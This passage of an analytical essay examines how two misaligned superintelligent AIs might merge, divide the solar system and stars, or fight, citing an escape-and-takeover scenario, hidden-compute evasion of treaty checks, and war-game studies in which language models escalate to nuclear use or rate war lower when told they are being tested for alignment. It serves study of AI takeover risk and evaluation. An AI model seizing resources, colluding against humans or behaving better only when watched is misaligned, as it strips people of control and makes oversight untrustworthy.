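Suppose A thinks a new reactor design has an 80 percent chance of working and B thinks it has a 40 percent chance. They start with equal weights. If the reactor works, the weights become 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1 in A's favour. If it fails, they become 0.2 to 0.6, or 3 to 1 in B's favour.

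In effect, the two AIs are betting influence over the joint agent, and each expects to gain. If each AI values every additional unit of resources as much as the last, the joint agent gives everything to the one with the higher weight. A therefore expects to get 80 percent of the world and B expects 60, while each would have expected only 50 from a fair draw.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 20 points from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, compared with 20 from an even split.

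No fixed weights can do this. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is below one-third, it gives it all to Bob. In between, it always splits the cake. At the boundaries, the robot could use the colour to break ties, but at least one of them would still expect no more than 20. Under Critch's rule, equal weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour when the cake is red, so she gets all of it.

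Dai's 2008 message ended with a different suggestion, to average the two AIs' beliefs as well as their utility functions. In the reactor example, the joint agent would start by giving the design a 60 percent chance of working. Observations would then move its beliefs towards those of whichever AI had predicted better, but would not change the weights on the two goals. In the cake example, the robot would think red and green equally likely and would split the cake. Alice and Bob would get 20 points each, though both would have preferred the bet.

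An outside adviser might well recommend averaging. Alice and Bob can't both be right, and once they know the colour, the bet has produced 30 points in total, while an even split would have produced 40. But A and B would both turn down the average, because each would be choosing by its own beliefs.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested Critch's rule in a small computer game. An agent moved across a grid for two principals, each of whom wanted it to reach a different goal. The first principal believed that every move would work, and the second believed that the agent would slip 20 percent of the time. In a world without slips, the agent set off towards the second principal's goal, then turned towards the first's after eight successful moves. The second principal had given those eight successes a probability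 of only 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, so its weight relative to the first's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value.

In a world with slips, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had thought this impossible, so its weight dropped permanently to zero. An AI that agreed to such a merger would therefore have a strong reason not to be completely certain of anything.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal expected as the game went on. In the world without slips, the expected reward fell sharply once the agent changed direction, and they noted that a party in that position may be tempted to stop cooperating. This would be a serious problem for two countries sharing an AI, but less so for A and B if they have already shut down.

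Critch's result also requires A and B to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B has seen test results that A hasn't, A should learn from B's pessimism instead of betting against it. Critch suggested that A might give up some weight in return for those test results. An AI also has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, because that could raise its starting weight.

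### Could A and B actually do it?

To merge, A and B need goals they can copy into a new agent. If training has spread A's preference for proofs throughout its neural network, there may be no utility function to take out and add to B's.

Dai had expected this objection and replied that the AIs might only have to find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes. They could then build an agent that maximised a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would probably still have to understand the networks to put the two scores on a common scale. Dai added that AIs that could separate out their goals would be able to merge, and would eventually outcompete those that could not. But A and B have only a few weeks. A joint agent that relied on pieces of their old networks might also find strange outcomes that scored highly but that neither AI wanted.

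Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* describes a way to get similar efficiencies without explicit utility functions. Companies stop growing partly because coordinating people gets harder as their number rises, but a company staffed by copies of one AI would have far fewer conflicts of interest. A and B would still have to agree on the joint agent's goals, since neither wants a world run by copies of the other, but they would have to get those goals right only once and could then copy the agent everywhere.

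One of the builders might also hide a flaw in the joint agent that favours its own goal. They could guard against this by using a simple design and giving each side a veto over every component. How well this works depends on how close they are in ability. If A is only slightly more capable than B, B can probably follow what A is doing. If A is eight times as capable, it may be able to hide a flaw that B would never find. B might then be safer dividing territory with A, because it could watch the border but couldn't fully check a joint agent.

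A and B could also fail without either one cheating. Critch and Russell point out that aligning an AI with even one person's values is very difficult. A and B exist because their own developers failed at it, and they could make the same mistake and build an agent that wanted neither proofs nor ratings. They would probably be much better at alignment than people are. They would also have reason to look for such a mistake together, because both would lose from it, whereas one side would gain from a hidden flaw in its favour.

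In the first bargaining example, a war was worth 50 percent of the world to A and 25 percent to B. If a merger would give A 62.5 percent and B 37.5, but a failure would leave both with nothing, A would rather fight once the chance of failure was above 20 percent. B would accept a chance of up to one in three. A merger also has to be better than dividing the world. If guarding the border would use up 5 percent of everything, and the shares were otherwise the same, A and B should merge only if they thought the chance of failure was below 5 percent. They could test the joint agent by giving it only a few resources at first, but an agent with goals of its own might behave well until it had more.

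Finally, today's AI systems can't merge in this sense, but the ability may develop gradually as AIs get better at cooperating. Some pairs may find cooperation much easier than others. People might then still be in charge when AIs were only slightly better at cooperating than humans, and have time to notice power becoming concentrated. Until AIs could merge, they might rely on laws and trade, as people do. Hanson doubted that AIs would be vastly better than people at coordination, and noted that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

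Gradual progress would not rule out an eventual merger, and in a fast takeoff the gradual phase might last only weeks. But A and B may be able to agree on a border well before either could check a joint agent, so they might start with a partition and plan to merge later. If one of them grew faster in the meantime, it would have a reason to ask for a higher weight in the merger.

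## Partition: dividing Earth and space

A and B would have to decide what to divide before they could agree on a border. Borders are also more awkward in space than on land.

### What there is to divide

In April, nearly everything A and B can use is on Earth: data centres, chip factories, power stations and the land they stand on. That could change within years or decades. The Sun contains 99.8 percent of the solar system's mass, and *How to make the future better* suggests that space resources could supply about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. Almost all other usable resources are around other stars.

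A and B could divide all this by region. On land this is simple, because each can watch the other's side of a line. But anything that orbits the Sun keeps crossing from one half of the solar system to the other, so they would have to divide space by planet, asteroid or distance from the Sun. Distance is a further problem because solar panels close to the Sun can shade those behind them, as an essay on space governance, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, points out. Each AI would want to build closer to the Sun than the other, up to the point where its panels would melt or become too hard to cool.

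They could also divide resources by type, with A taking the chip factories and B the power stations. Each would then depend on the other, which would help keep the peace only until one could manage alone.

A third method is to share output. A and B would run the solar panels together and each take half the power. Neither would gain by shading the other, and both would benefit if the panels improved. But they would need meters that both trusted, and whoever controlled the switches could cut the other off.

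Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) mentions three possible ways to divide other stars. Under "finders keepers", the AI that can launch the most probes first gets the most stars. An auction favours whichever AI is richer at the time. An agreed allocation could still be bad, but A and B could settle it before either launched anything. They might each take half the sky, for instance, which would put most of A's stars far from most of B's.

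### Trading near resources for distant ones

Splitting everything equally is often wasteful. Suppose A wants proofs soon, so it values the solar system at 90 points and everything beyond it at 10. B is more patient and values them at 30 and 70.

| Division | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of both | 50 | 50 |
| A gets three-quarters of the solar system, B gets everything else | 67.5 | 77.5 |
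| A gets the solar system, B gets everything beyond it | 90 | 70 |

Both AIs do better under either trade than under the equal split. They would still argue about the terms, since A prefers the last row and B the one above it. If they valued near and distant resources in the same proportions, they could not both gain from this kind of trade.

The trade is also riskier for B than the points suggest, because an AI needs nearby resources to reach distant ones. Forethought estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. If A held the whole solar system, it could break the deal within hours. It might also be able to stop B's launches, for example by blocking the lasers that push B's spacecraft. So B should launch its own probes before it hands over its share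 of the Sun.

### The Consensus-1 scenario

The AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, describes such a trade in detail. It illustrates how the bargain might work but is not evidence that one would happen.

By December 2027, there are three major AIs. Deep-2 is China's leading system and controls much of the country's military technology. Agent-4 has escaped from an American company and runs on the computers of more than a dozen governments. Deep-2 and Agent-4 are both misaligned, and they work together because neither could seize power alone. The third, Elara-3, is aligned with the United States.

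In November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. They also expect to fall behind, because the United States has far more chips for improving Elara-3. But they have conventional and biological weapons, and an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre has brought several countries close to war. When the United States responds with restraint, the two AIs decide they probably can't provoke a conflict big enough for them to win, and they contact Elara-3 to make a deal.

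Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth, so they leave it to Elara-3. Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any government that hosts Agent-4.

Elara-3 accepts so little because it dreads a war more than Agent-4 and Deep-2 do. The AI Futures Project describes those two as closer to risk-neutral. They expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, and they think whole galaxies are worth risking destruction for. Under Fearon's formula, if Agent-4 and Deep-2 still had a 10 percent chance of winning, Elara-3 would give up 75 percent of space only if the fighting itself were at least as bad for it as losing 65 percent of space.

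The three AIs can no longer rely on mutual dependence to enforce the bargain, since Elara-3 might soon become superintelligent and easily defeat the other two, or those two might develop a decisive weapon first. So the three decide to design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Publicly, Consensus-1 will police an arms-control treaty between governments. It will also uphold the division of space, which only the most senior American officials know about.

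Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 will take nearly a year. Until then, the parties rely on measures that inspectors can check by looking. They shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing power below 5 percent of the total, and the United States watches for new biological weapons.

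These measures badly damage the economy. Over the following months, tamper-resistant devices that show auditors what each server is doing make it possible to reconnect the chips. The first of the new chips arrive in spring 2028, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI hardware. A speed limit on AI development replaces the ban. The AIs are still only fairly certain that they have built the bargain into Consensus-1's goals, but the bargain holds, and decades later each AI gets its share.

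The people behind the scenario have doubts about it. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's war games. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. The main author found it just as plausible that the deal would collapse, and had it hold largely because that was easier to model. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations' interests, but both ran into problems. Consensus-1 comes from AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario, and the author wasn't sure whether its return reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

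With only A and B, neither side would make concessions to prevent human deaths, so their shares should depend more on their strength than in the scenario. Both might want Earth, at least at first, so giving it up would be a greater loss to them than it is to Agent-4 and Deep-2. The three AIs in the scenario also make their deal before any of them is superintelligent, when governments can still shut down data centres, but A and B would have to slow themselves down.

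### Growth and hidden resources

A treaty can fix how much territory each AI has, but not how quickly each one develops it. Suppose A and B start with equal halves of the solar system and equal industry, and A's industry doubles every four weeks while B's doubles every five. After 40 weeks, A has four times as much industry as B. If B sees this coming, it has a reason to attack before it falls too far behind, which is the usual motive for preventive war.

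If both halves contain the same amount of material, B should eventually catch up, some time after A has used all of its material. So an equal partition is most fragile in the middle of the expansion, when both sides are growing fast and neither has filled its territory. A speed limit like the one in the scenario would help, and so would sharing output instead of territory.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates how quickly one builder of a Dyson swarm, a huge collection of solar panels around the Sun, could pull ahead of another. Once the panels power the making of more panels, the first builder's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years. A rival that started four years later would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. At that growth rate, a three-week head start gives a lead of only about 7 percent. If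 the swarm doubled every month, as a commenter on the essay imagined, the same head start would give a lead of more than 60 percent. The commenter added that no faction with the technology would wait a year to begin, so gaps of several years are unlikely between two AIs that both understand the race.

One AI might also build in secret. Solar panels a few millimetres thick are almost invisible from Earth when edge-on, and a builder could work on the far side of the Sun or pretend to be mining asteroids. The essay gives only about a 20 percent chance that somebody could hide a swarm this way, and not for long. Another commenter thought that an effort larger than the Apollo programme would be conspicuous. A and B could also put sensors all over the solar system, which would be much harder to hide from than telescopes on Earth.

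Hidden computing power may be a more immediate danger, because a small hidden reserve matters more when a treaty makes deeper cuts. The scenario keeps undeclared chips below 5 percent of the world's total, but its treaty leaves only about 10 percent running openly, so a cheater with 5 percent would have half as much computing power as everybody else combined. The cheater's chips would also keep their high-speed connections, while the declared ones would not.

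An AI that got into space first might try to keep the other on Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether someone could fill the orbits around Earth with debris to make launches too difficult for everyone else. This may not work very well, because better shielding would protect rockets and add a large but manageable amount of weight, according to Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*. There may be much better ways to block launches, though. A and B could reduce this danger by agreeing to leave Earth at the same time, with similar equipment.

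### Attack and defence across space

If defence is much easier than attack, a partition can survive some cheating and unequal growth. In space, whether defence is easier depends heavily on distance. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg, a futurist, says that someone on Mars would have months to move out of the way of a missile. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are all very dangerous. Sandberg thinks defenders have the advantage on the largest scales, but finds it very unclear who has it on the scales in between.

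The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considers three kinds of weapon for a war between two galaxies that have both reached the limits of technology. The first is an enormous laser, which could deliver about a thousand times as much energy each second as it would take to blow the Earth apart. It gives no warning, since nothing can travel faster than its light. But the attacker has to aim using old light from the target, and by the time the beam arrives, anything that changes course at random will have moved.

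The second weapon is an object moving at close to the speed of light that can steer towards its target. Because it is slower than light, a defender may see it coming, and only has to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. The third is an invasion fleet, which has to slow down when it arrives. Its engines would be visible for thousands of years, and it would face a defender whose industry is all nearby.

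The delays shrink in proportion to the distance. The table assumes that the missile travels at 90 percent of the speed of light and that the defender sees the launch.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | Warning before a missile hits |
|---|---|---|
| Sun to Earth | 17 minutes | 55 seconds |
| Sun to the nearest star | 8.5 years | Nearly 6 months |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | About 280,000 years |

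Millidge, who is not a physicist, concludes that defence is strongly favoured between galaxies but has only a small advantage between neighbouring solar systems. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives defenders a larger advantage between neighbours, estimating that a star system with a Dyson swarm could defend itself with a fifth of the energy its attacker uses, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. A defender can rebuild on the spot, while an attacker 100 light years away has to wait a century to find out whether its strike worked. Both sources' estimates are informal.

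If a defender needs only a fifth of its attacker's energy, B is safe with more than a sixth of the pair's total, so even an 80-20 split could last. If a defender needs only a twentieth, B is safe with about 5 percent. But if attack and defence are evenly matched, any difference in growth puts the weaker side in danger. Defenders may have no advantage inside the solar system, where A and B start, because the delays there are so short.

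Newly settled systems are vulnerable too. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* predicts that attackers will have the advantage for the first 20 years or so, until the settlers have built a primitive swarm. Since A's and B's probes would leave the same star at about the same time, they could reach many systems within a few years of each other and fight over them. A and B therefore have a good reason to assign the stars before anyone launches.

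Forethought expects that once both sides are established, the first allocation could last indefinitely if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. In *War in space*, Wiblin similarly describes a stable outcome in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own territory than by invading its neighbours. If the allocation is permanent, the original bargain matters more, because an AI that accepts 30 percent may never get another chance to ask for more.

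Defence still uses resources. In Millidge's analysis, the safest civilisation gives up fixed sites and spreads out across billions of habitats that move at random. This puts its computers further apart, which slows any mind that runs across them. The slowdown might matter a great deal to A if long proofs need one large, dense computer. Planets can't dodge, so whoever keeps Earth in a partition has an unusually easy target to defend.

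### Partition compared with merger

A partition requires much less of A and B than a merger does. They don't have to extract their goals from their neural networks or put those goals on a common scale, and they can begin with physical inspections. Each also keeps control of its own share, so B doesn't risk being left with nothing because it got a low weight in a joint agent. They can try a partition on a small scale and go back to bargaining if it fails, which they couldn't do after a merger because both would have shut down.

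The disadvantage is that they have to keep guarding the border and watching each other grow. This burden is heaviest at the start, when they share one planet and one star. Later, distance may make much of this unnecessary. Merging also has less benefit at those distances, because signals between the parts of a merged agent would take years or millions of years, so the parts would have to act mostly on their own. A common authority may therefore be most useful in the first few years, and Consensus-1 is an attempt to provide one.

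Forethought suggests that two powers could create such an authority without a central enforcer by agreeing that every military and law-enforcement AI on either side must obey the treaty. They would train an AI to uphold the treaty's text, keep copies in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Each side would need to interpret the other's AIs well enough to know that they had this goal, which nobody can do yet.

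An enforced partition is also a singleton if no one can overrule the enforcer. Suppose A and B each hold 40 percent of military strength and the enforcer holds 20. If A breaks the treaty, B and the enforcer outmatch it by 60 to 40. But A and B could still abolish the enforcer together, so it can decide a conflict between them but can't overrule them both. If the enforcer instead holds 60 percent, it can defeat both at once and no longer needs their consent, so the partition is effectively a singleton.

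Consensus-1 is close to the second case. It runs on most of the world's AI chips and upholds each AI's share of space. A reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario called it an "Earth-ruling superintelligence" and imagined it using robotic police against anyone who took more than their share. Its job is narrower than a merged agent's, since it decides who owns a star but not what the owner does with it. But its designers take much the same risk, because neither of them will be strong enough to correct a mistake in its goals.

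## War: how a fight between near-equals could go

Suppose A and B agree on neither a border nor a merger, and A attacks in May. Both have had working defences since April, so B survives the attack. To keep going, each AI needs computers, electricity, factories that can replace its losses, and copies of itself that the other side hasn't found, and what happens next depends on these. Nobody has seen a war like this, so any account of it is partly guesswork. One kind of war could also turn into another.

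### Forms the war could take

The shortest war would be a contest over computers and networks, in which each AI tries to disable or take over the other's data centres. Speed matters most, because a machine lost in the first hour can't help in the second. Capturing hardware is also better than destroying it. Suppose A and B each start with 50 units of computing power. Under the simplest contest success function, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If A destroys 10 of B's units, it has 50 against 40 and a 56 percent chance of winning. If A captures them instead, it has 60 against 40 and a 60 percent chance. Such gains build on each other, so even a contest between equals could produce a single winner within days. It could also stall if both sides cut their machines off from every network the other might reach. They would then have to fight over buildings and power lines.

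They may need people for that, because in the first weeks humans still run most of the power stations, chip factories and armies. A and B might therefore fight through states, each telling its host government that the other AI is the greater danger. People could distrust both AIs and still obey the nearer one for fear of the other. The conquistadors fought among themselves while conquering Mexico, yet they commanded native allies who outnumbered them by about a hundred to one.

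A proxy war would move at the speed of governments and factories, so it could last months or years. The AI with more industry and more obedient hosts would have the advantage and might end up as the only power. But neither could fully control its proxies, some of which have nuclear weapons, and a war that wrecked the power grid could ruin both AIs. This danger is greatest while they depend on people. An AI that had built its own robots and power supply could keep fighting after its hosts made peace.

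The war could also become a long stalemate. If B has 20 hidden copies and A has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each, A has only a 12 percent chance of finding them all. To stay in the war, B also has to rebuild faster than A can search. If neither can defeat the other, they may make a deal or keep fighting until there is little left to win.

Slantchev notes that the second ending is possible even when both sides always choose their best strategy, because total losses in a war can still exceed the value of the prize. A can't recover its past losses, so each week it compares only what it would lose in another week with what it might gain. Suppose another week of fighting would set A back by 2 percent of the prize's value, with a 5 percent chance that B gives up during it. A should keep fighting, and the same is true each week that those figures hold. If B holds out for 51 weeks,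 which would happen about 7 percent of the time, A will have lost more than the prize was worth.

Kokotajlo has speculated that the war could be much milder, fought through manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking. An AI that saw it had been "checkmated" would quickly surrender and keep some smaller influence over the future, and perhaps nothing would be destroyed. He based this on a rough historical trend towards treating the defeated less harshly. Hunter-gatherers often killed the men of a defeated tribe, farming societies sometimes settled for tribute, and modern states at least have rules about how to treat the losers.

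A quick surrender requires both AIs to expect the same result and the loser to trust the terms. Suppose A has a 95 percent chance of winning, and finishing the war would use up resources worth 10 percent of the prize for A and 2 percent for B. Fighting on is then worth 85 percent of the prize to A and 3 percent to B, so A would gain by offering B anything less than 15 percent. But once B has disarmed, A could take everything. If A offers 10 percent, B should accept only if it thinks A is more than 30 percent likely to keep its word. B might therefore insist on keeping some hidden copies or weapons, which A would be reluctant to allow.

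The idea that a beaten side still has something to bargain with goes back at least to Paul Kecskemeti's 1958 RAND study *Strategic Surrender*. According to Slantchev, a senator mistook the study for defeatism, and Congress banned the use of tax money to study surrender of any kind.

### How fighting can lead to a deal

Most wars end while both sides could still go on fighting. Slantchev argues that this happens because battles show who is stronger, so the two sides' expectations converge until there is a deal that both prefer to more war.

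Suppose A has a new weapon that neither AI has seen in use. A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war if the weapon works and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. Each side would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize by fighting. A thinks the weapon is 80 percent likely to work, while B thinks it is only 30 percent likely. A therefore wants at least 67 percent of the prize, but B will concede at most 57 percent.

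In general, this kind of optimism rules out a deal if

(difference in beliefs) × (difference the weapon makes) > (combined costs of war)

Here the left side is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the right side is 0.1.

Now suppose they fight, and A wins two battles out of three if the weapon works and one out of three if it doesn't. Both AIs update their beliefs after each battle.

| A's wins minus its losses | A's belief that the weapon works | B's belief that it works | Smallest share A accepts | Largest share B concedes |
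|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 67% | 57% |
| 1 | 89% | 46% | 71% | 63% |
| 2 | 94% | 63% | 73% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 77% | 74% | 76% |

Once A is three battles ahead, a deal is possible at about 75 percent. If the weapon doesn't work, A will probably discover that too, and a deal becomes possible once A is four battles behind. The example ignores the damage from each battle, which would also change what is left to divide.

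Talks could not have done the same, because weak sides also claim to be strong and some strengths have to stay secret. In 1950 the United States looked for signs that China would enter the Korean War and found none, so American troops advanced into North Korea. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers there. Slantchev thinks revealing these soldiers would have persuaded the Americans to stay out, but it might instead have led the Americans to bomb them. Once the soldiers attacked, China had no more reason to hide them. Similarly, if A knows of a secret flaw in B's software, it has much less reason to keep the flaw secret after using it.

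This process only works if the war lasts more than one battle. If the first attack destroys B, the information arrives too late to help. The evidence can also mislead B. Even if the weapon doesn't work, A has a one in 27 chance of winning the first three battles, and B would then concede far too much. Two AIs might learn much faster than armies do, because they could fight thousands of small clashes over networks in an hour. But each might save its best weapons for later, and the small clashes would then reveal little about a larger war.

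Information also doesn't solve a commitment problem. If A attacks in May because B will be much stronger in June, winning a few battles won't make B's promises more reliable. That war has to continue until A has destroyed enough of B's advantage, or until the two sides find a way to make promises binding.

### The 2024 escalation study

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave as players in simulated wars. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now very old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

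In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, from disarmament and trade deals to nuclear attack. Each simulation started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. With ten runs for each combination of model and starting point, there were 150 simulations.

All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant overall decline in escalation in any scenario. They also tended to build up their armed forces, even though they could have disarmed. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, escalation rose by more than 50 percent in a single turn, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen.

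Nuclear attacks were rare in the models with safety training. When there was no initial incident, they made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 made none. They made up 7 percent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which once explained a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results. They had also given some of the countries conflicting goals. Another weakness is that GPT-3.5, one of the most escalatory models, wrote the summary of each turn, whichever model was playing.

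### Nuclear crises in 2026

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

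At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of all-out nuclear attack | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the options were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating move the models made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

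GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games against other models. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint, and some predicted more of it just before GPT-5.2 attacked, which suggests that relying on a rival's past behaviour is risky. But the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

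The rules explain some of the violence. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, so a concession made a losing position worse. In some scenarios, Payne also told the models that their opportunity might not come again, then counted their talk of running out of time to act as support for theories of preventive war.

The game also included accidents, which could replace a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more severe. A critique on LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents never made an action milder. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both of them GPT-5.2's. The critique adds that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11 percent of its actions. The 95 percent figure is much higher because it counts every game with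 even one use by either side.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a very different result. Its AI players governed two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goal mattered more than any general tendency to escalate. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's game explains the different result.

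### Simpler tests

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a game with little besides the decision to attack. In each round, the players chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the possible results for a player were attacking an opponent who did nothing, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini played 80 games of each version. Games had a limit of ten rounds, which the players were not told in most versions.

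| Version | Games ending in war | Average peaceful rounds before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

The messages helped even though nothing made the players keep their promises. Nearly all wars in the ordinary two-player game began in the first round, before either side had learned anything about the other. The table also fits the theory that players cooperate less when they know which round is the last. If both players expect an attack in round ten, they have no reason to hold back in round nine, and so on back to the first round. The models' training data includes a great deal of game theory, though, so they may partly be repeating it.

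Other studies test one decision at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. On questions about escalation, the rate at which models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of actual nuclear use, at 1.9 percent, but also the highest rate of choosing not to escalate, at 58 percent. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's general tendencies.

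Small changes in presentation can also change models' answers. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight of its models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a fixed history of rising tension and asked for one final move. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the strike was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues found that some models were far less likely to recommend a strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

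*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the result that most weakens such tests as a guide to real behaviour. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, giving 12,800 ratings. Half the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence reduced the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

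It also changed which factor most affected the models' ratings. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceptive, but a misaligned AI would have an obvious reason to behave better when it knew people were testing it.

### What carries over to superintelligences

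None of these experiments tests an AI fighting for goals of its own. The models play national leaders in stories that resemble the Cold War, and losing has no consequences for them outside the game. A and B would be fighting over their own hardware and everything they want. They could also have options that these games leave out, such as merging, inspecting each other's code or making binding promises. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended war games with language models are useful for exposing failures but can't establish that a system is safe, partly because a model judging the moves can itself introduce escalation.

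We can therefore probably learn very little about A and B from the exact percentages. Some of the comparisons may be more useful, because arguments that don't depend on language models also support them. Deadlines and additional rivals should make war more likely, while communication should make it less likely. A faces a deadline in the May example, since its position gets worse every week. League and Dawson's result is also relevant, because A and B would both have strong goals from the start.

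Greater ability could reduce some of the violence. The models in Payne's games sometimes noticed a danger but failed to predict the attack that followed. Two superintelligences should make fewer such mistakes, although each would face a much more capable opponent. Safety training is less reassuring, because GPT-5.2 abandoned its restraint under a deadline and a misaligned AI may not have kept any such restraint from its training.

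If A and B came from systems like today's, they might inherit some of those systems' habits, at least in the first weeks. Refusing to concede would be especially harmful. In the surrender example, B would turn down a trustworthy offer of 10 percent even though fighting on was worth only 3. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of his game are a simpler explanation. Researchers could test that explanation with a game in which a losing player keeps more by giving in early than by fighting to the end.

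## Whether humans could bargain with rival AIs

A and B would both need people in the first weeks of a war, so humans might be able to bargain with their help. An AI that wants proofs has no more loyalty to an AI that wants high ratings than to humans, so either might offer people a share of the world in return for help against the other.

### What a weak ally is worth

Suppose A has 52 units of strength, B has 48 and humanity has 10. Under the simplest contest success function, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, so B's chance is 53 percent if humanity helps B and 44 percent if humanity helps A. The nine-point difference is humanity's share of the total. It would be the same if A had 80 units and B had 20, so under this formula a weak ally is no more valuable in a close contest than in a lopsided one.

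Humanity could have bargaining power even if it is much weaker than either AI, provided that small advantages decide wars. If the stronger side always wins and humanity has 10 units of strength, its support decides a war between A with 52 units and B with 48, but makes no difference if the split is 80 to 20. In the close case, any two of the three parties can beat the third, so humanity is as useful a partner as A.

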